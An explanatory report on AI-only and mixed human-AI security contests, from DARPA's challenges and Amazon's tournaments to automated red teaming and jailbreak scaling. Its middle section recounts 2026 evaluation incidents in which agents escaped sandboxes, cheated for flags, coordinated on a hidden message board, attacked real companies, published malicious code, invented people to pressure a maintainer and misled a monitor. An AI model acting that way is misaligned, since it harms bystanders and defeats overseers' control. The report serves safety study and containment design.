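DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, the first hacking tournament played only by machines, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Over 100 teams entered and seven reached the final, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system, software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. The network had no outside connection, so the builders could only watch. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, shows that the systems played 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

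The game was an attack/defence CTF with purpose-built programs. In each round, a system's score for each program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell when a program was slow, broken or offline. Security ran from 1 to 2 and fell when rivals broke in. Evaluation also ran from 1 to 2 and rose when the system broke into its rivals' copies. A perfect system would therefore earn 400 points per program. A system that did nothing would earn 200 as long as no rival could break into the program, and 100 once a rival could.

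Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points, although Communications of the ACM reports that it had an availability crisis midway. It also did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) calculated from DARPA's published data that a machine that never did anything would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. From round 38 on, more than half the match, Mayhem's score in every round was within 100 points of the idle machine's.

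The calculation may overstate how well the idle machine would have done, because it counts only attacks that worked against at least one competitor and so misses any that came after every competitor had repaired the flaw. Still, it shows that the systems gained little from most of their activity. A clumsy repair lowered a system's availability score, which multiplied its other scores, and a system lost security points only if a rival broke in. fuzyll thinks the rules were sound and blames the immaturity of the systems.

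Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in DEF CON's own CTF. That year's game used the machine contest's format, which should have helped Mayhem. It finished last with 72,047 points, about 2% behind the next team, while the winners had 113,555, according to the organisers' results (LegitBS, 2016). Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams several times during the game.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

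DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 with the US health research agency ARPA-H. This time, the systems could use language models, and they searched real open-source software for flaws instead of attacking each other. Each system played red when it proved a flaw existed by producing an input that triggered it, and blue when it repaired the flaw without breaking the program.

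*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on all seven finalists' code and the organisers' database. The organisers planted 63 flaws in software that included image libraries and medical programs. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that language models couldn't just reproduce the answers from their training data. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others only a recent change to it. Eight tasks had no planted flaw and tested only whether a system would find real ones.

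A semifinal in 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. After three unscored rehearsals, the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each finalist had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scoring rewarded repairs more than discoveries and penalised delay and error. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize.

### How many flaws did the machines find?

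Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme manager's slides from the day, gives the success rates as 77% found and 61% repaired, while DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% and 68%. The rates differ because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63.

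| | Of 70 (first count) | Of 63 (corrected) | Of the 54 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found: 54 | 77% | 86% | |
| Repaired: 43 | 61% | 68% | 80% |

The systems repaired 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA's article confusingly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified".

These totals count every flaw that at least one system found, so a hospital that installed only the winning system should expect less. Team Atlanta's system won, but it failed on one Java project in which other teams found flaws. The improvement since the semifinal, when the systems found 37% of planted flaws and repaired 25%, also partly reflects a rule change. Teams in the final could get credit for repairing a flaw they hadn't proved themselves, which the semifinal rules didn't allow.

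The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. Shortly after the final, DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 repairs. The software's maintainers had found and repaired one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs. Neither source explains the difference, though later checking may have confirmed more of the systems' reports. Every team found at least one real flaw, which is perhaps the contest's most useful result because people were already using the affected software.

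The systems also look fast and inexpensive. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, compared with two hours at the semifinal. DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, where companies pay outsiders up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting flaws.

Carney's $152 is the cost per successful submission, not per flaw. A submission could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, or $8,300 for each one repaired, not counting the real flaws. A single buyer might pay less per flaw, since seven systems were searching the same software. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, based on the shares of its budgets that Zhang and colleagues report. These figures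 exclude the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, Team Atlanta, so they had some reason to favor its engineering. But the records of when each system stopped working support their conclusion.

| Team | Score | Correct submissions | Main trouble |
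|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | Failed on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | Inactive after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | Inactive after the fourth phase; many errors |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | Many errors |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | A configuration fault |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | A bug in submitting repairs |
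| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | Crashed after proving one flaw over 1,200 times |

Most of Team Atlanta's lead came from the later phases, when its closest rivals had stopped. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving flaws but earned little for repairs because of its bug. Theori led Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind. Those errors cost it $1.5 million, the difference between the second and third prizes.

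To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried basic tools on them. Fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, running on a model from early 2025, repaired 33 when given proof of each flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three. But the basic tools had easier conditions, because the fuzzer tested only the parts of each program that contained a flaw, and neither tool had to divide its time among dozens of tasks.

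The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to language models' ability to understand code. In 15 of the 22 cases, the task concerned a recent change, which narrowed the search.

The automatic checks on repairs were less reliable. Twenty of Claude Code's 53 repairs passed every automatic check, but people who read them found they were wrong. One repair to an image library stopped a crash but made the library produce the wrong colours along edges. Claude Code's repairs and those of a second simple agent cost about $341 in model fees, and checking them took two person-weeks. A contest can therefore generate repairs far faster than people can check them properly.

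### The same model in attack and defence

The agents in *Cybersecurity AI*, published in October 2025, had to protect a running service from a rival, which no system in the AI Cyber Challenge had to do. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The two teams got identical machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. The 23 matches used 20 different machines according to the text, but the results table lists 19, four of them used twice.

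As the previous section reported, the defenders did better than the attackers only when they didn't also have to keep their services running. That advantage came partly from having the easier task. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacker started with only a network address. A defender also succeeded if it repaired a single flaw, even if others remained, whereas an attacker had to find a way in and use it before time ran out.

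Staying online was harder because the defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, including remote login settings, and the organisers' software recorded the resulting outages. Seven of the 46 teams repaired a flaw, stayed online and kept the attacker out, but some of them may have faced an attacker that found nothing.

Uptime also decided most of the matches. Twelve of the 23 were draws, usually because neither side captured a flag and both kept everything running. Only three of the 11 wins came from captured flags, and in the other eight the loser had more trouble with its own services.

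A single match proves little. Four machines were used twice, and on three of them the second match ended differently from the first, even though the model was the same. The agents also weren't fully independent, since people sometimes had to redirect them when they got stuck.

### Amazon's tournaments

With 15-minute matches and so many draws, that trial couldn't show whether either side improves with practice. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition of a contest that gave ten university teams several chances to improve, over three tournaments and a final in 2025. Five teams built automated attackers. The other five all started with the same small language model from Amazon and built coding assistants, which write software on request.

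An attacker won a conversation if the assistant produced insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. Each attacker met each defender in 200 conversations of up to five exchanges, which made 25 match-ups and 5,000 conversations per tournament. Amazon also tested whether the assistants were still useful. In the first tournament, one defender won 87% of its conversations but finished fourth because it had become much worse at ordinary requests.

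Adding up the five defenders' results gives these totals:

| Tournament | Insecure code | Help with a cyberattack | Defenders' average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 967 | 587 | 69% |
| Second | 1,378 | 237 | 67% |
| Third | 1,039 | 178 | 73% |

Sahai and colleagues write that the defenders became consistently safer. The steep fall in help with cyberattacks fits that claim, but the overall success rate hardly changed because the attackers also changed, concentrating more on insecure code. When both sides change, the success rate can't show how much either has improved. The defenders may have improved a lot while the attackers nearly kept up, or neither may have changed much. Playing the third tournament's defenders against the first tournament's attackers would help to distinguish these explanations.

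The rankings also swung widely between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues think this happened because defenders trained on the attacks that had just beaten them. Successful attackers therefore gave their opponents the most training data, and the weakest defenders got the most of it. More frequent tournaments, with rankings based on several results, would reduce the swings and give teams less reason to save their best techniques for later.

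Getting used to certain attackers can leave a defender vulnerable to a better one. In the third tournament, the second-placed defender won at least 82% of its conversations against each of four attackers, including all of them against the weakest, but only 34.5% against the fifth. Its average win rate of 82.9% was a poor guide to how it would do against that attacker.

People still did much of the judging. Software checked for insecure code, but three human experts labelled each remaining conversation, and the cost was one reason each match-up was limited to 200 conversations. In the final, eight human judges attacked the assistants themselves, reviewed a sample of the automated attacks and chose the winners. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won for defence and Purdue University for attack, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*. The Czech runner-up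 welcomed the human judges as a remedy for the limits of automated scoring, in an interview published by its own university (AI Center CTU, *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals*).

### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Between Amazon's tournaments, the university teams improved their systems by hand. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step too. In its first experiment, a red agent attacked a pharmacy management application that had ten known flaws and reported what it found. A blue agent used the report to change the code before the next round. Both agents ran on the same Gemini model, and neither received further training.

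The share of flaws repaired with the service still working reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth. The researchers also ran a version in which the agents cooperated instead of taking opposing roles. Its repairs disabled services in up to 60% of cases, while repairs in the red-blue version disabled none. The researchers' explanation is that the blue agent could learn from precise attack reports what to change, so it had less reason to delete or rewrite things at random. That would be valuable to defenders, given how often the agents in *Cybersecurity AI* broke their own services. But the test covered ten flaws in one application, so each flaw accounts for ten percentage points, and the result might not carry over to other software.

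In the second experiment, the blue agent improved a filter that protects a chatbot from jailbreaks. The filter stopped none of the red agent's attacks at first and 45% by the fourth round. The average length of a successful attack rose from 1.5 turns to about 11. The filter rarely blocked harmless requests.

The researchers also tested later versions of the filter against attacks from earlier rounds, a kind of comparison missing from Amazon's results, and found that the newer versions handled the old attacks better too. They then tried four outside collections of jailbreak prompts. On one of these, the filter improved only from 96% to 99% because the original had little room to improve. Yet the original filter had stopped none of the red agent's attacks, which is another example of how far a fixed test can overstate a defence.

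### What changes without people

The clearest gain is that organisers can repeat a match, because software can start again from the same state, while people get tired and remember the last game. Repetition shows how much of a result was luck. It would have been cheap in *Cybersecurity AI*, where all 23 matches cost a total of $194 in model fees. Organisers can also change one thing at a time, such as the model or the time limit, and see what difference it makes.

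Machines can also play enough rounds to detect rare failures, though copies of one agent may try only a few different ideas across thousands of attempts. Amazon reduced the scores of attackers whose successful attacks were too alike, which gave them a reason to vary their methods.

Complete records are another advantage, if the organisers collect them. DARPA published 37 gigabytes of data from the Cyber Grand Challenge, and an outsider used it to discover that an idle machine would have come third. The AI Cyber Challenge's records were worse, because teams chose which logs to upload, partly to save computing time, and the entries weren't always in order. Zhang and colleagues usually couldn't tell why a system had found or missed a flaw. Even complete logs might not have shown why, because each system ran several techniques at once.

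The most serious risk is that both sides share the same blind spots. Suppose a program has ten flaws and the model on both sides can recognise only eight. Red finds the eight, Blue repairs them, and every later attack fails. The final score makes the program look secure, although two flaws remain. More rounds wouldn't reveal them, and neither would a second pair of agents built on the same model.

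Planted flaws are a partial remedy for blind spots that the players share, because the organisers know what there is to find. In the AI Cyber Challenge, all seven systems missed nine of the 63 flaws, even though the teams used different models and techniques. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that fuzzing also missed seven of the nine. In a contest scored only by what the players found, nobody would have known about any of the nine. But planted flaws reveal only the blind spots that the organisers thought to test, and real software may contain other kinds of flaw that the players all miss.

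Players can also become good only at beating each other. A blue agent that always faces the same red agent may learn that agent's habits, and an attacker that learns to beat one defence may lose its ability to beat others. Organisers can check for this by bringing back old opponents, adding attackers built on different models, and inviting people to attack the finished system. Amazon and *RvB* both used some outside test, which strengthens their claims of improvement.

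A machine-only game tests how systems perform when nobody can step in. When Trail of Bits' system went quiet after the third phase, its builders couldn't restart it. At a company, someone on duty probably would have. The ranking is therefore a fair test of systems meant to run alone for days, but a poor guide to which one would help a security team most. Without people involved, an agent might also start acting outside the game unnoticed, so the environment itself has to enforce the rules.

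## How are AI players kept inside the game?

Human players share a sense of what is off limits, so the rules don't have to cover everything. Testers who can't get into the hospital that hired them won't attack a different hospital with a similar name, because they know it would be a crime and no client could want it. Organisers don't rely on this completely, and CCDC disqualifies teams for attacking anything outside their own network. Still, students already know that a real company isn't part of the exercise, while AI agents may need to be told. In 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations while playing security games.

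### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit flawed software to retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, used flaws in the store to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their tasks.

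Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. But when the agents' activity crashed the package store in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the board. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had made a new board by 8 July.

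OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude, playing a CTF, had broken into real organisations' systems. Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, had built the environments. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

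The first search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it attacked | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | It recognised that the company was real but didn't stop for that reason |
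| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry, where it published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed | The session ran out of time |
| A research model, not for release | Another organisation's system, after its own target had shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Another organisation's machine, after it had accidentally cut off its own target | It used up its budget |

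The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

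### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet, so Claude could arguably have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models, had stopped on its own.

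In September Anthropic still blamed the faulty setup, but it now also saw two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that their targets were real. The other was recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. In July Anthropic had mostly relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning, but this time its researchers ran experiments to check.

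Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the output of each action it had carried out, without the rest of the session. They judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original session, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

The researchers also replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its attack, and edited what it had just seen. When they added signs of a real system, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet made it abandon its route every time, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package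 in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. More evidence that the company was real therefore barely changed its behaviour, and it continued in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading. An explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

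The research model's good behaviour seems to have been partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the model's session from the moment it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These results show that the July explanation was incomplete, though not wrong. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four cases. But if the setup had been the only problem, Mythos 5 should have stopped when it saw clear signs that the target was real, and it continued. The evidence that it knowingly deceived itself is much weaker. Anthropic looked for this in the model's internals and calls the results inconclusive. The replays also began partway through a session, so a model may have continued partly because the record showed it already misbehaving.

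### How often would it happen again?

Anthropic built simulated CTFs in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. An AI model ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In a test of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving someone, 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

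The real incidents were rarer. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate was much higher in AISI's exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts it at 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, for Mythos 5. The rates differ so much partly because the test conditions differed. Anthropic's review covered many models and tests, AISI's runs used one hard challenge with open internet access, and the simulated CTFs had no permitted solution at all. An organiser can't assume that any of the three rates will hold in another game.

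The improvement in newer models is also hard to interpret. Whenever a model did severe harm in Anthropic's simulations, its reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake, which it was. A newer model might stop in a real situation, or it might wrongly convince itself that the situation is at least partly fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the newer models did better because their training improved or because they realised they were being tested.

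Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a reason not to dismiss the simulations. In AISI's replications, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

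Anthropic's account still lacks an outside check. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published any findings from it by early December. The report it did publish, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is about the OpenAI incident.

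### What organisers now need

The incidents suggest five requirements for running a security game with AI players. Most of them appear in the practices Anthropic set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases said which systems Claude could attack. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also wants these written as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply if the agent finds a connection, and not as claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false, the agent may conclude that the internet it has found must be fake.

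Mythos 5 broke the stated scope in most of the simulated CTFs in Anthropic's later experiments. For this model, that casts doubt on Anthropic's view in July that a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier.

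**Verified isolation.** Anthropic asks testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Such testing would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's cases. It doesn't guarantee containment, because OpenAI had also tested its environment and its agents still escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

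**AI players can be given a way to quit.** Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit when it lost its target, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. Anthropic later replayed the research model's session with a working way to quit and a promise that it wouldn't be penalized for quitting. When the replay started from the point where the target had shut down, the model quit within four turns every time. When it started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

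Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that each task is solvable. This makes sense for puzzles, but a game that uses real software may have no known solution, in which case it matters more that the player has a working way to quit.

**Live monitoring.** AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring about three days after the behaviour began, then shut everything down within an hour. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI staff must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

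A player can mislead the monitor too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews sessions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused, so hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution.

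**Duties for outside builders.** Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection, and Anthropic admits that third-party tests were the main gap in its security work before the summer. It paused outside testing of unreleased models and has asked every organisation that tests them with reduced safeguards to commit to its practices. A competition that borrows or rents its range has the same problem and should name someone to check the connection before each run.

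### Realism against containment

AISI had given agents internet access because human attackers can use it to download tools and look things up. An agent tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. AISI accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding detailed controls on what agents can reach. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

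For most games, the loss of realism seems small. Organisers can put the necessary tools and documents inside the range, and a CTF with an invented company doesn't need to involve anyone outside the game. The loss is greater if the game tests how well an agent researches real people or finds its way around the open internet. Even then, slightly underestimating an agent's ability does less damage than an attack on a bystander.

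Realistic ranges cause another difficulty, because they teach players that a system can look real and still be part of the game. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases its models towards assuming that they are in one. An agent that can't tell whether a system is real needs a rule that applies either way, such as leaving alone anything outside the scope.

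### Players that refuse a legitimate role

Some AI players instead refuse to do what the game allows, like the attackers' models that wouldn't touch the simulated water plant at the CCDC final. A refusal can make it look as if the blue team stopped an attack that never took place, so organisers should count refusals separately from failed attacks.

To let AI models play, testers usually switch off the safeguards that block hacking. When Anthropic ran its commercial filters on the sessions from its first three incidents, the filters stopped each one almost at once because the instructions described an attack. Claude could not have played with the filters on, but without them only its own judgment could keep it from attacking the real companies. OpenAI similarly found that running its models with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure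 by a factor of more than 100.

A more permissive filter might let the game proceed and still stop a player who leaves it. Anthropic tried one that allows normal CTF activity. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because its attack looked so much like an ordinary CTF.

Training involves a similar compromise. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without these exercises because its employees found that version more usable and it had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake and no longer thinks the exercises were a major cause of laziness.

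### Cheating that spreads

OpenAI's agents also influenced each other. One of them hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents read the board, decided the activity was wrong and refused to join. In AISI's exercise, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

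Agents also used the message board to share ways of cheating. Some explained a route they had found to the internet, and others then used it. OpenAI believes that agents picked up the habit of leaving messages from training in which they were supposed to work together. In its invented but typical example, an agent offers its answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. Serious cases of such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. OpenAI's account doesn't show how many of the agents would have cheated without the board, since many were already looking for shortcuts.

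Communication between agents is a problem for scoring as well as safety. If 100 copies of an agent can read each other's notes, one copy may find a shortcut that the other 99 then use, and the organisers will learn little about the agent's skill from the 100 successes. Disqualifying the copy that found the shortcut won't help if the others have already read its notes. Organisers who want independent results therefore have to isolate the players from each other as carefully as from the internet, and check shared storage for messages. If agents play as a team and need to communicate, the monitor has to cover their messages too.

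## Should people stay in the game?

A person can take part in a red versus blue game as an attacker, a defender, a director of AI agents, a rule-setter or a judge. The case for replacing people is strongest for attackers and weakest for rule-setters, so one answer can't cover all five roles. On the evidence up to December 2026, this division of labour looks sensible:

| Role | Who should hold it | Main reason |
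|---|---|---|
| Attacker | AI agents for most attempts, plus some skilled people | Agents can try more attacks, but people still find flaws that agents miss |
| Defender | Agents for watching and investigating, people for risky changes | A mistaken repair can shut down a whole network |
| Director of agents | A person | Agents get stuck and leave the scope |
| Rule-setter | A person | Someone has to answer for any harm |
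| Judge | Software for clear-cut results, people for the rest | Agents make false claims, and harm often depends on context |

### People with and without an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people alone, people with an agent, and an agent alone on the same test network. Forty people each spent eight hours on a penetration test. The researchers paired them mainly by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also ran the agent once without human direction. Experts scored each confirmed finding from 1 to 8 according to its severity.

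| | 20 people alone | 20 people with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found flaws inside the internal network | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Acted outside the scope | 2 people | 15 people | Yes, 73 times |

The agent clearly helped. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher and found more. But the highest score, 158, came from someone working without it, while the best score with it was 135. That person earned about 30% of the unaided group's points, and the group's median score was only 13. An exceptional tester can still beat everyone who has an agent, but an organiser can't count on finding such a tester.

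The agent alone scored above the average of both groups but didn't get past the outer part of the network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and agents can get further together than either can alone. They may be right, but a single run is weak evidence. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting in as the people who used it, one run would still fail 35% of the time. A stronger model might not have needed help, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in all 12 runs.

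### Cost, speed and coverage

The usual reason for replacing human attackers is that they are slow and expensive. OpenAI's early red teaming relied mostly on people, such as the outside experts who tested its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Its later paper, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), describes a mix of manual, automated and combined testing. Automated attackers could produce many more examples, but they tended to either repeat known attacks or invent new ones that didn't work.

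By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by having it play against models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt injection test, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and argues that human exercises can't supply enough attacks, or enough variety, for such training. In 2024, by contrast, automation lacked variety. OpenAI still plans to use human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red.

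The gap between 84% and 13% probably exaggerates GPT-Red's lead over the best people. Nasr and colleagues warn that open contests attract many beginners and people who submit attacks almost at random, so average results can make human attackers look weak. In the researchers' own contest, people beat software when judged by the crowd's best result.

Practice against the target also matters. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in the *GPT-Red* technical paper that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, only roughly matched the human average when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, but did much better when it could first test its attacks on the target, as GPT-Red could. They add that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find kinds of attack that it never considers.

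Whether automation saves money depends on who is paying. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of training for OpenAI's recent main models, and OpenAI keeps it for internal use, so a hospital can't use it. The hospital would realistically choose among human testers, a general-purpose agent, and testers who use one.

Software also makes a test easier to repeat. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against a series of its models, and its success rate fell below 4% on GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so part of the drop may reflect familiarity with them. Wallace and colleagues also tried attacks that people had written for an earlier contest, and none worked. Those attacks were a fixed list, though, so a new attempt by skilled people would be a harder test.

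### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Human attackers may also stop representing the real threat well. This is already a concern in AI control, and a similar problem could arise when people try to trick a chatbot that reasons better than they do.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how the capability gap between attacker and target affects jailbreaks. They tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model attacking the other using methods that imitate human attackers. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

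Their formula uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turn a share of 50% into 0 and a share of 90% into about 2.2. If A is the log-odds of the attacker's test score and T is the log-odds of the target's, the typical relationship is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (A − T) − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the test. The formula then predicts that the attacker would succeed on 64% of harmful requests against a target that scores 80%, on 31% against an equally capable target, and on 11% against a target that scores 95%. An attack on a request counts as a success if at least one of up to 25 attempts works. If this is right, a human red team will find fewer and fewer flaws as models improve, even if the remaining flaws are serious.

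The forecast is weakly supported because no human attackers took part. It assumes that a person attacks as well as a model with the same test score. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people keep learning, can carry a trick from one task to the next, and discovered some strategies that automated methods don't naturally produce. The assumption is also doubtful because general capability isn't a reliable guide to skill at attack. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5 and became a much better attacker through specialised training.

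How well the developer trained the target to refuse also matters. Some of Meta's early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted. In *ACEA* (2026), which pits AI attackers against AI defences, the same attacker, facing the same defence, had no successful attacks on one target model and 21 in 30 rounds on another. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that more capable attackers generally got further, but that extra capability stopped helping when the target's refusals were firm enough.

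The forecast also assumes that human attackers' abilities will stay the same, although criminals and testers can both use new models. For computer security, the most realistic opponent is probably a skilled person with several AI agents, the combination that won the car-hacking contest at DEF CON in August 2026. Pairing people with agents doesn't solve the problem for AI control, where the model may be able to outthink the person directing the test.

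### Shared blind spots

A human attacker might notice things that an AI attacker and its target both overlook. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the unaided group made 16 findings that nobody with the agent made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. However, the people with the agent made 58 findings that the unaided group missed. The published totals also imply that the agent running alone made eight findings that none of the 40 people made. A client who can run only one kind of test should choose people with an agent, but would learn more by adding another kind.

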